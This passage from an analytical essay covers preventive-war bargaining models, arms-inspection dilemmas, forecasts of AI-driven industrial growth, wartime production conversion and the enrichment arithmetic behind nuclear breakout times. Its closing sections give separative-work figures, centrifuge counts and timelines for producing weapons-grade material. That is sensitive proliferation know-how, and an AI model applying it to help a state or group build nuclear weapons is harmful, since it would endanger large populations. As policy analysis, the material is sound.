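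Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike, which immediately lowers its own odds of winning. If war again destroys a fifth of the benefits, bargaining fails when striking first rather than second raises a state's probability of winning by more than 0.25. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone often causes war, since states have usually lived in peace for years with the same weapons. A rearmament race might be an exception, because the advantage appears within weeks.

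The argument so far treats the shift as permanent, but B can usually rearm too. A's lead then creates a period when B is weaker than it will be later, which strategists call a window of vulnerability. During this window A is the state in decline, and the same argument applies to it. Suppose that B's chance of winning falls to 0.4 for nine weeks and then returns to 0.7, and that war costs each side 0.1 a year. If A attacks during its lead, it can expect 0.5 a year. If it waits, it gets only about 0.41 a year even if B concedes everything for those nine weeks, so A attacks. If war costs each side 0.2 a year, attacking gives A 0.4 and waiting gives it about 0.51, so it waits.

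For a very short lead, A attacks if the temporary swing in its chances of winning is larger than both sides' combined yearly war costs. This is Schelling's fear about the winner of the race, but it applies only when the swing is that large. The rule assumes that A can fight the whole war at the odds it has during its lead. If the war lasts longer than nine weeks, B's new weapons arrive before it ends, and A's advantage is smaller than the rule implies.

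### Arming that a rival may not see

In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts result from a decision to invest in arms. If state B can see state A's decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters A from arming, and peace holds. If A can arm unseen, it may be tempted to present B with a finished arsenal. B knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that A is arming.

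In the example above, B gets 0.6 a year before the shift and 0.3 after it, so preventing the shift is worth three years' benefits. Suppose a strike would stop the arming, but B would lose one year's benefits by launching it. B then gains by striking if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that A is arming. If B would lose only 0.3 of a year's benefits, any chance above one in ten is enough. When the chance is about one in ten and B judges it correctly, nine out of ten strikes hit a state that was not arming. Mistaken strikes therefore become more likely as strikes become more effective and the attacker loses less by launching them.

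Arming may also fail or take an unpredictable amount of time. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model the spread of a new military technology, where a state has to weigh how likely, how lasting and how large a shift in power would be. In the one-year example, if the 0.3 fall happens only with some probability each year, B fights when that probability is above about 15 percent. A country that could rearm quickly but is unlikely to do so can therefore live in peace with its neighbor, as long as the neighbor also believes rearmament is unlikely.

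### Why inspection doesn't simply solve this

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections often fail to solve the problem of unseen arming because inspection that reassures one side also exposes the other, the conflict that Mazarr conceded for virtual arsenals. The inspecting state needs a minimum level of openness to rule out cheating, but too much openness lets it learn enough to gain from breaking the deal itself. No deal works if the openness needed to rule out cheating is more than the other side can allow without giving the inspecting state a reason to break the deal.

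Their main example is Iraq after the 1991 war. Iraq had nothing to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that the weapons programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its conventional forces because it feared revealing weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections.

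Their model also gives a way to test what fast production does to a treaty. Let *λ* be the chance that a cheat finishes its weapons before the other side can respond, and *τ* the chance of catching it if it hasn't finished. The deal gives the two sides a joint gain *S*, which is the most that the inspecting state can offer as a reward for complying. Cheating costs *k*, and becoming armed brings a prize *W*. Leaving out discounting, a deal without inspectors holds if

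$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda W - k$$

This example uses invented values of *S* = 2, *W* = 10 and *k* = 0.1. If factories are slow and *λ* is 0.05, the right side is 0.4. The left side is 0.29 when *τ* is 0.1, so the deal fails, but raising *τ* to 0.5 through better monitoring brings the left side to 1.05, and the deal holds. If factories are fast and *λ* is 0.9, the right side is 8.9. The left side can't exceed 2, so the deal fails even if *τ* is 1 and unfinished weapons are certain to be detected, because nearly all cheating finishes in time.

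Coe and Vaynman assume that *λ* is small, so that the other side can always react quickly. Fast factories make that assumption false. A treaty could still survive in the fast case if the prize, *W*, fell from 10 to a little over 2, which might happen if the victim could rearm almost as quickly as the cheater. Kahn and Schell relied on the same effect. Past some speed of rearmament, an arms limit therefore depends much more on the victim's ability to respond than on inspectors.

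Inspections that reassure a rival also expose the inspected state, and this trade-off would be worse if ordinary factories could make weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the underlying dilemma: almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to limit military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. An inspector checking whether a general-purpose robot plant had made missile parts might need its production records, software and supplier lists. Those would reveal much about the whole economy, including how to cripple it.

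### When doubt protects

Refusing inspection can make both sides safer. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have tried to build advanced weapons. Some leaders of the big power would attack in any case, and some never would. Others are opportunists, who attack if they know the small power is unarmed and hold back if they think it is armed and run by a normal government.

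If inspections reveal everything, an unarmed small power is exposed to opportunists, so it has a strong reason to arm. If nobody inspects, doubt about whether it is armed protects it, and it has less reason to pay for a weapons program. The big power in effect commits itself not to exploit the other's weakness by giving up inspections. A demand for inspections therefore raises the risk that the small power will arm. Without inspections, though, some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed.

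Doubt invites attack in Debs and Monteiro's model but deters it in Baliga and Sjöström's because the attackers fear different things. Debs and Monteiro's B fears that A will soon have weapons, which a timely attack would prevent. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist fears that the weapons already exist and that it would face them if it attacked. If rearmament takes three weeks, a rival has only three weeks in which it could attack before the weapons are finished. Most doubt would then be about whether an arsenal already exists, which tends to deter. It would deter less if the attacker thought it could destroy the new weapons on the ground. Baliga and Sjöström also allow for a "crazy" government that might, for example, give its weapons to terrorists. An opportunist sure that it faced such a government would be more eager to attack if the weapons existed.

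### If rearmament is too fast to strike

If A can finish its weapons before B notices, B can no longer deter A by threatening preventive war, the threat that kept the peace in Debs and Monteiro's transparent case. Whether B still has a motive for preventive war depends on what it could gain by attacking before A has decided to rearm.

Suppose first that A's factories would survive B's opening blow. If B attacked today, A would start making weapons, and B would face them three weeks later. B's odds of winning are therefore almost as bad now as they would be after A rearms. Let them be 0.45 now and 0.40 then, with *δ* and *c* as before. B's loss from waiting is 0.045 and the most A can concede is 0.065, so there is peace. The motive for preventive war has almost vanished because the shift in power already happened when A built the factories.

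If B could destroy A's factories in a surprise attack, its odds in a war would be good now but poor once A had rearmed, and it would gain nothing by waiting for evidence that A was rearming. B would have a motive to attack the factories even in peacetime, for as long as they were vulnerable.

The most dangerous period would probably be the years when one state is building automated industry and its rival is not. The shift in power is still ahead, and the plants are few enough for the rival to destroy. Once both states have many factories spread across their economies, the motive for preventive war should weaken, although the short leads described earlier could still tempt one side to strike during a crisis.

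A strike on factories also has to delay the shift in power for long enough. If delaying the shift saves B 0.3 of the benefits each year, a strike that loses B one year's benefits is worthwhile only if it sets A back by almost four years. Factories that can build factories might recover much sooner. That would discourage a single large raid, but B might instead try to occupy the country or topple its government, which would stop the rebuilding altogether. B might also raid repeatedly, since a strike that loses it a tenth of a year's benefits would be worthwhile if it delayed A by about four months.

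Powell describes another reason to attack that does not depend on a shift in power. A state may prefer war if deterring a rival forever costs more than the expected cost of eliminating the threat. Automated factories could weaken this motive by making weapons cheap. They could also strengthen it by forcing B to watch A constantly and keep its own factories ready for decades.

### Models of AI and sudden power

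Recent writing on AI applies the same reasoning to a state that might gain overwhelming power from advanced AI. That shift would be broader than rearmament, but rivals face the same choice between waiting and attacking early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each major power deters dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This resembles the transparent case of Debs and Monteiro, where the threat to stop a visible program deters a state from pursuing it.

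Deterrence by sabotage works only while projects remain visible and vulnerable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to keep AI systems from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage projects, and governments may be too slow to develop the means to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Fast, dispersed factories would also be hard to sabotage, since hacking one plant would do little to slow rearmament.

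A formal comparison appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize for success is worth more than

$$\frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* the cost of striking. Let *I* be 1 and *π* be 0.5. If failure brings nuclear retaliation with *D* = 100, the prize has to exceed 102. If the rival has no weapons ready and *D* is only 5, the prize needs to exceed just 7. Disarmament thus removes much of what makes a first strike unattractive, and fast rearmament restores some of it, because the victim can soon retaliate. In the paper's model of an AI race there is no such brake. Whoever wins dominates completely, so nobody can retaliate, and a state that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely.

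*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines ways the United States could credibly commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One obstacle is that a penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but be trivial to a state that has become far more powerful. Another is that a government's aims can change, so evidence that its present leaders are peaceful may not reassure anyone about their successors. The first obstacle especially weakens public promises, since an aggressive government could make them and then break them once it was strong. Measures that would make an attack very difficult or impossible avoid this problem, but the most effective ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

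Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, because a rival that doubts whether the United States will gain such power, or would use it, needs less reassurance. In the earlier example, B fought if it thought the yearly chance of the sudden shift was above 15 percent, so convincing it that the chance was 10 percent instead of 20 would keep the peace. Patell and Guest also suggest that a rival might accept a lead it expects to be temporary. That holds only if the leader doesn't see its lead as a chance it must use before the lead ends.

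Bargaining models of preventive war assume that leaders notice a coming power shift and weigh its consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that governments would fight a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss the threat as science fiction, and destroying a rival's program might not be feasible. It is also hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Automated factories look harmless too, but governments already understand what missiles do, so they may take a rival's ability to mass-produce them more seriously than a forecast about superintelligence.

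## Estimates of how fast automated factories could build weapons

How fast automated industry could rearm a country depends on how quickly it adds factories and robots (growth) and how quickly existing factories switch from civilian goods to weapons (conversion). Suppose a country's factories make 1,000 machines a week, 20 of them missiles. If industry doubles once a year, three weeks of growth raise missile output from 20 a week to 21. If half the factories switch to missiles, missile output rises to 500 a week. An arsenal rebuilt within weeks therefore has to come mostly from conversion, while growth determines how much industry there is to convert.

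### How fast an automated industry could grow

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast industry could grow if robots and AI did all the work and no other technology improved. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize.

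The estimate takes four steps:

1. The American tables for 2017 show what each of 402 industries uses up to make a dollar's worth of output, such as the ore, electricity and machining needed for aluminum.
2. Companion tables show the machines and buildings each industry needs and how fast they wear out.
3. Binder replaces every worker with robots and computing power, and adds these to what each industry has to buy.
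4. All output goes back into production. Binder then finds the mix of industries that lets everything grow at the same rate without any industry running short, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann.

In symbols,

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry, *Ax* is the materials and parts that production uses up, *Dx* is the replacement of worn-out equipment, *Kx* is the stock of equipment and buildings, and *g* is the growth rate.

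In an invented example, an industry uses $60 of equipment to make $100 of goods a year. Parts and power take $50 of that output, and replacing worn-out equipment takes $6. If the remaining $44 all goes into new equipment, the stock grows at 73 percent a year and doubles in about 11 months. In today's economy, people consume about four fifths of what is left after parts and power, or $40 of the $50. Replacing worn-out equipment takes another $6, and investing the remaining $4 would double the stock in about ten years. Investing the $40 as well would achieve little today, because nobody would be free to work in the new factories.

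With the real tables, Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if new plants take time to build. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), a technical version of the argument, the economy still doubles in just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times his central estimate.

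The first doubling would be slower, since today's economy makes few robots and is short of the machine tools needed to build more. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* projects that during this period, output of machinery and metals would double within months, while electricity would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Weapons production draws heavily on machinery and metals, so it could probably rise well before the whole economy had doubled.

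That model assumes a single planner who makes the best possible investment in every industry, but actual rearmament is less orderly. *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reported that Congress's audit office found in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements.

If two countries both double output annually and one starts two years earlier, it produces four times as much as the other. If both reinvest only half their output, the same head start lets it produce about 2.3 times as much. This advantage creates the pressure to start first that Gubrud feared from self-copying machines.

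### From a year to weeks

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster eventual pace in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect three stages:

- AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from people moving into manual jobs.
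- Robots replace human workers and build more robots. The number of robots doubles about once a year at first.
- Very small machines build things on an atomic scale. The number of machines might then double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take this limit from animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

Binder, like Davidson and Hadshar in the Forethought note, estimates that robot industry would initially take about a year to double. Their estimates then diverge because Binder holds technology fixed, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would have to double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

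The table below shows what that implies. It starts with robots doubling once a year and ignores shortages of materials and delays in building factories.

| Doublings of the robot stock needed to double the growth rate | Time until robots double every three weeks | Increase in the robot stock by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 years | 16-fold |
| 3 | 5.6 years | about 4,000-fold |
| 5 | 9.4 years | about a million-fold |

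A doubling time of weeks would therefore arrive after years of rapid growth. Building delays would push it back further. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026) gives a simple formula for a one-industry economy:

$$g = r\,e^{-gT}$$

*r* is the growth rate without delay, and *T* is the time between making a machine and putting it to use. To double every two weeks with no delay, an industry would have to produce the value of its own equipment about once every three weeks. With a three-month delay, it would have to do so about 31 times a week. Better factories alone can't reach that rate, so new plant would have to be ready for use within weeks or days. The third stage therefore relies on tiny machines, which are faster to build.

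Binder's own faster estimate in Part 3 is a doubling time of four to eight months. It assumes that the automated economy does without offices and other things that exist only for human workers, and uses methods that need less machinery. Some of those methods are decades old. American steel mills used more workers and less equipment per ton in 1947 than in 2017, which would be an advantage once labor was cheap.

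Energy could also limit the pace. In the comments on a forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader objected that a new energy source has to produce as much energy as was used to build it before it can support further growth. Another replied that no law of physics requires solar panels to take a year to do this, and that duckweed can double within days. Duckweed shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it doesn't have to make machine tools, and nobody has designed a factory that copies itself nearly that fast.

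### Reasons to expect slower growth

The economists Jones and Tonetti forecast a much slower acceleration, because output depends on every task in a chain, including those that people still do. In their preliminary results, output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. They warn that the numbers may change, since they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation proceeds.

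Binder replies that a few tasks that can't be automated would matter less than this suggests. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That seems right over several years, but the argument is weaker for rearmament because people from unrelated jobs can't learn to handle explosives in three weeks.

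The larger disagreement is about whether AI will be able to do nearly all physical work. Binder accepts that forecasts of slow growth might be right if full automation never arrives. One person who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder online commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder does argue that competition would make such growth hard to stop, since a country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them, but this is a political judgment that the tables can't test.

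Input-output tables have worked well for more modest questions. In 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. But that economy already had its factories and workers. Binder's calculation gives good reason to think that materials and machinery wouldn't prevent yearly doubling once robots could do the work. It can't show when such robots would arrive, and it doesn't estimate how many weeks a tractor factory would need to start making missiles.

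### What conversion has achieved so far

Past wars give some idea of how long factories take to switch to making weapons. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, compares yearly growth in production before and after sudden jumps in demand. The last column converts these growth rates into doubling times.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Time to double |
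|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Even when governments could turn car factories over to military vehicles, doubling production took about half a year at best. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but building that industry from almost nothing took four years. Denain and Rivière estimate that retooling an American car plant for a new product now takes 6 to 10 months. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost doesn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries. These cases all relied on human workers and managers, so they don't set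 an upper limit on what robots could do. They do show that conversion takes more than a building and a workforce, because the machines must also suit the new product.

Simple drones are an exception. Ukrainian producers began in small workshops rather than traditional factories, and their output reached nearly five million in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's site Vision of Humanity. In July 2026, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and planned to reach 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). He had first pledged one million, a target that skeptics doubted. Larger drones are harder to make. Ukraine was producing about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and wanted to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day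 Against Russia* (2026).

At 10 million a year, a country that had lost all its small drones could make a million more in a little over five weeks. Rebuilding a stock of these drones within weeks is therefore already possible without full automation, if the production lines are running. China has a larger industrial base to convert. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories, and Chinese firms sold close to 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025.

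The American company Anduril tried to design its Arsenal-1 weapons plant in Ohio for speed. The plant produced its first Fury, an uncrewed combat aircraft, in July 2026, 557 days after the company announced the project, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) describes a surprisingly manual process, in which workers move the aircraft through 22 largely bare workstations. John Malone, who runs production of the aircraft and previously worked at Tesla, said that trying to automate everything had threatened the ramp-up of Tesla's Model 3. Anduril prefers to do jobs by hand first to learn which ones are worth automating.

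Arsenal-1 therefore provides little evidence of how fast a fully automated plant could work, but some evidence of how to make one easy to convert. Anduril avoids large fixed machines so that it can move space and workers between products, and it says that 94 percent of the Fury's components are commercially available, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Its initial goal is about 50 aircraft a year, which extra shifts could raise to 150.

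Small delays still add up. With one shift, an aircraft would spend five days at each station, or 110 days on the line. Three shifts would cut the total to about 28 days. Workers also needed a special cart to hold the aircraft, and each new version took about eight weeks. A factory that switched to an unfamiliar weapon would face dozens of such problems, although robots and AI design might solve many of them in parallel.

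American shell production shows how far output can fall short of plans. The Army wanted 100,000 rounds of 155 mm artillery ammunition a month by October 2025 but was making 36,000 in March 2026, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). Output is limited by the supply of metal shell bodies. To help, the Army spent $469 million on a plant in Mesquite, Texas, whose three lines were meant to make 30,000 shells a month. Two years after it was built, the plant had produced no acceptable parts, according to CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026).

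General Dynamics, the contractor at Mesquite, had better results at a later stage of production. It automated a plant that fills and packs the same kind of shell, work it had never done before, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*. But a fast filling line can't raise output without enough metal bodies to fill. Other programs have also run years late. Peck (2026) reported in *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* that by late 2026, the contractor for a new tank round had delivered 1.5 percent of the rounds due since 2021.

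### Which bottlenecks automation would ease

Automation would help most with repetitive work in established processes. Robots could run extra shifts immediately, move between production lines and handle explosives without risking lives. They couldn't do much to speed up the chemical steps, because solid rocket propellant has to cure in the motor and a new chemical plant needs time to reach steady production. Making many more rocket motors would also require new plants, which would take months to build even with robots.

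Automated industry could end a shortage of machine tools by making more of them, which is why machinery doubles within months in Binder's model. The supply of some other parts would take longer to expand. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of reducers, the precision gears in robot joints, could support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times the number produced in 2025. They think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. An early automated economy might therefore have capable AI but too few robots to convert its factories quickly.

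Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggested that advanced chips could be the slowest to double, because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he conceded that his tables might hide a shortage inside a larger industry. Conversion avoids much of this problem by taking chips from civilian products. Russia's V2U attack drone, for example, uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a commercial computing module. Makers of very large numbers of autonomous weapons would compete with data centers and robot factories for chips, and a government could decide who got them.

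Some testing can be done before a country rearms. AI might find faults in a design sooner, and robots could inspect parts around the clock, but somebody still has to show that a new process makes parts that meet the specification. Mesquite failed at this step. A government can prepare by making a small batch in a civilian factory, correcting the process and keeping the instructions on file. When the government decided to rearm, the factory would be repeating a process it had already used.

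Shortages of rare materials are the hardest to solve with automation. China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity, and since 2025 it has restricted rare earth exports more tightly. About 1,900 American weapons systems contain a total of over 80,000 parts that need minerals under Chinese control. Adding robots doesn't help a country refine ore it doesn't have, and opening mines and refineries elsewhere takes years. The supply of fissile material limits nuclear weapons production even more tightly.

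A stockpile of parts can cover a shortage during the few weeks that matter for a surprise build-up. The magnets for a million small drones would fit in a warehouse, and a country could buy them without any advance in AI. A country with flexible factories, a tested design and a store of the parts it can't make quickly could probably rebuild some kinds of arsenal within weeks, long before its industry was doubling in size every year.

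## Fissile material as the slow step in nuclear rearmament

A state without nuclear weapons can't buy highly enriched uranium or plutonium on the open market, so it has to make its own, and this has usually taken longer than any other step in building a bomb. In a talk on latent nuclear powers, Fuhrmann (2024) divided the work into getting the fissile material, turning it into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to a delivery system. He called the first step "by far the most difficult".

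Fissile material is hard to produce mostly for physical reasons. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has almost identical chemistry, so states separate the two with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges that exploit the small difference in mass. Plutonium is made in a reactor, where neutrons convert some of the uranium-238 in the fuel, and a chemical plant then has to extract it. A small team can work on a weapon's design years in advance without any fissile material, so design rarely determines how long rearmament takes.

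Enrichment stops being the slow step if a state does most of it in advance, as Iran had by 2025.

### Breakout time as a division

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium processed with how far the two isotopes have been separated. Breakout time is roughly the work still needed divided by the work the centrifuges can do:

$$\text{breakout time} = \frac{\text{SWU still needed for one weapon}}{\text{SWU per week}}$$

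The figures in this example come from Goldston (2026), *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine weapons if enriched further. Enriching the whole stock to 90 percent would take 564 separative work units (SWU), or about 63 per weapon. A single cascade of 175 linked IR-6 centrifuges does 912 SWU a year, or 17.5 a week, so it could produce enough material for a weapon every 25 days.

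Iran had already used about 55,330 SWU to make this stock, roughly 99 percent of the total. Each weapon would therefore take about 6,200 SWU starting from natural uranium. The table also includes uranium enriched to 20 percent, using the Arms Control Association's figure that reaching this level takes about 90 percent of the effort.

| Starting material | SWU still needed per weapon | Time with 1 cascade | Time with 100 cascades |
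|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,200 | 6.8 years | 25 days |
| Enriched to 20 percent | 620 | 8 months | 2.5 days |
| Enriched to 60 percent | 63 | 25 days | 6 hours |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because that is when most of the uranium-238 is removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to four at 20 percent enrichment, two thirds at 60 percent, and about a ninth at 90 percent. Separative work isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but going from 60 to 90 percent clearly takes very little of it.

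One hundred cascades is about the size of North Korea's program. The research organization VERTIC estimates North Korea's capacity at 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon, that would supply about 13 weapons a year.

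Dividing the separative work needed by enrichment capacity gives a minimum time, which can be far too short for highly enriched stocks. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the combined capacity of Iran's two main plants in early 2025 at 59,000 to 78,000 SWU a year. At that rate, 63 SWU would take less than half a day, but the American estimate was up to a week. The difference is presumably due to reconfiguring the centrifuges, breakdowns, wasted material and other factors left out of the formula. More centrifuges would therefore have done little to shorten Iran's breakout time.

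Iran could have quickly enriched enough uranium for nine weapons, but the material for a tenth weapon would have had to come from less enriched uranium and would have taken much more work. A state starting from natural uranium has no such fast start, so its second weapon takes about as much enrichment as its first.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, which kept the estimated breakout time at about a year. The Congressional Research Service notes that this estimate covered only declared plants, although American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Officials also expected that returning to the same limits would no longer restore a full year, because Iran had since learned to run better centrifuges.

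### How small states learned to build centrifuges

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department science adviser, studied how countries acquired their first centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly all states could build the basic type, developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or export-controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The technology had stayed the same while ordinary industry improved.

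Kemp said in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, but that running a research and development program remained hard. His examples were Libya and possibly Iraq, where political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held the work back. AI could plausibly supply some of the engineering judgment and project management that such countries lacked, but it would help less where officials hide failures from their leader.

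Kemp concluded that governments should focus more on why states want nuclear weapons, since denying them technology no longer works well. Most of the countries that mastered centrifuges did not go on to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's data set contains about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

A state that can build centrifuges cannot necessarily rearm quickly. With one cascade as good as Iran's, it would need almost seven years to enrich enough natural uranium for its first weapon. For small programs, the slow step is making enough centrifuges, a manufacturing problem that automated industry might solve.

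### The plutonium route

Automation would help less with plutonium, because some of the delays come from nuclear physics. A reactor makes plutonium only as fast as it burns fuel. The spent fuel is then so radioactive that operators normally leave it in a pond for months while the most intense radioactivity decays, and automation can't speed up that decay.

North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon, for example, probably shut down for refueling in August 2024, according to *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025). The country started reprocessing the fuel about five months later, in late January 2025, and apparently continued until September. The campaign probably yielded four to six kilograms of plutonium, less than the IAEA's benchmark of eight kilograms for one weapon. Producing this plutonium took about 13 months from the shutdown, on top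 of the time the fuel had spent in the reactor.

A country could shorten the reactor stage by running several reactors at once, since each would have to make less plutonium. But it would first have to build the reactors and a plant to process their fuel, and such projects have been slow. China's two new breeder reactors at Xiapu, which can produce plutonium as well as electricity, each took about six years from the start of construction to trial operation, according to Zhang (2026). *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (IPFM, 2026) reports the start of a plant that had taken roughly a decade. Japan's large reprocessing plant had been under construction for three decades when von Hippel and Takubo reviewed the industry in *Banning Plutonium Separation* (2022).

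Robots could probably cut these construction times a great deal, and they could do repairs in areas too radioactive for people. Even so, a state that started with no reactor would have to build one, run it, let the fuel cool and then process it. These steps can't overlap much, so the plutonium route would probably take at least a year or so, however good the factories are.

### What automation could speed up

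Uranium enrichment has no fixed delay like the one for spent fuel to cool before plutonium is extracted. Centrifuges work in parallel, so ten times as many can do the same enrichment in about a tenth of the time. The time between deciding to rearm and having enough fissile material then depends mainly on how quickly a state can build an enrichment plant, which already varies widely between countries.

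| Plant | Construction began | Expected or actual start |
|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, North Korea | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Lanzhou, Hanzhong and Emeishan, China | late 2024 | late 2026, normal operation in 2027 |
| Urenco's new plant in New Mexico | August 2026 | 2032, full capacity in 2036 |

Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026) gives the date when work started at Yongbyon. Burkhard and Bridges report that the outside of the main building looked finished after about six months, so the remaining year went mostly on security, cooling, power and the interior. Zhang dates the Chinese plants from satellite images, and IPFM's *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) gives the dates for the American plant. The new plant in New Mexico will have a capacity of 2.1 million SWU a year, slightly more than the 1.5 to 2 million that Zhang estimates for each of the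 three Chinese plants. A similar job is therefore taking about two years in China and about six in New Mexico. Physics can't explain most of that difference, and likely causes include licensing, suppliers and how urgently the buyer needs the output.

Robots that could put up the building and make the centrifuges might cut the time needed to build an enrichment plant to several months. Mining need not be a bottleneck for long, since von Hippel and Takubo cite an official estimate that known uranium resources would last today's reactors more than 135 years. A state could also buy a reserve of natural uranium in advance, as it could with magnets. New plants would still need testing before they ran properly, and Zhang does not expect China's new plants to reach normal operation until 2027.

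The number of centrifuges needed would depend heavily on the starting stock. Producing material for 100 weapons in ten weeks from natural uranium would take about 620,000 SWU, or some 620,000 centrifuges like Iran's IR-6. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent would take about 6,300 centrifuges. Ukraine makes about 190,000 drones a week, based on President Zelensky's July 2026 figure of 10 million a year. A highly automated industry might therefore be able to make even 620,000 centrifuges, though they are much harder to make than drones.

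Separative work is already no longer the slow step for a country with a large nuclear power industry, because it wouldn't need to build new enrichment plants. A large power reactor needs about 130,000 SWU a year, which is also enough to make roughly 20 weapons from natural uranium. Zhang expects China's total capacity to reach about 14.4 million SWU a year by 2027, enough for 45 weapons a week by the same arithmetic. The Dutch plant at Almelo, with 5.1 million, could supply about 16 a week. These plants make reactor fuel, and their operators would need time to adapt them. In the Netherlands, international inspectors would also be watching.

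### Material from dismantled weapons

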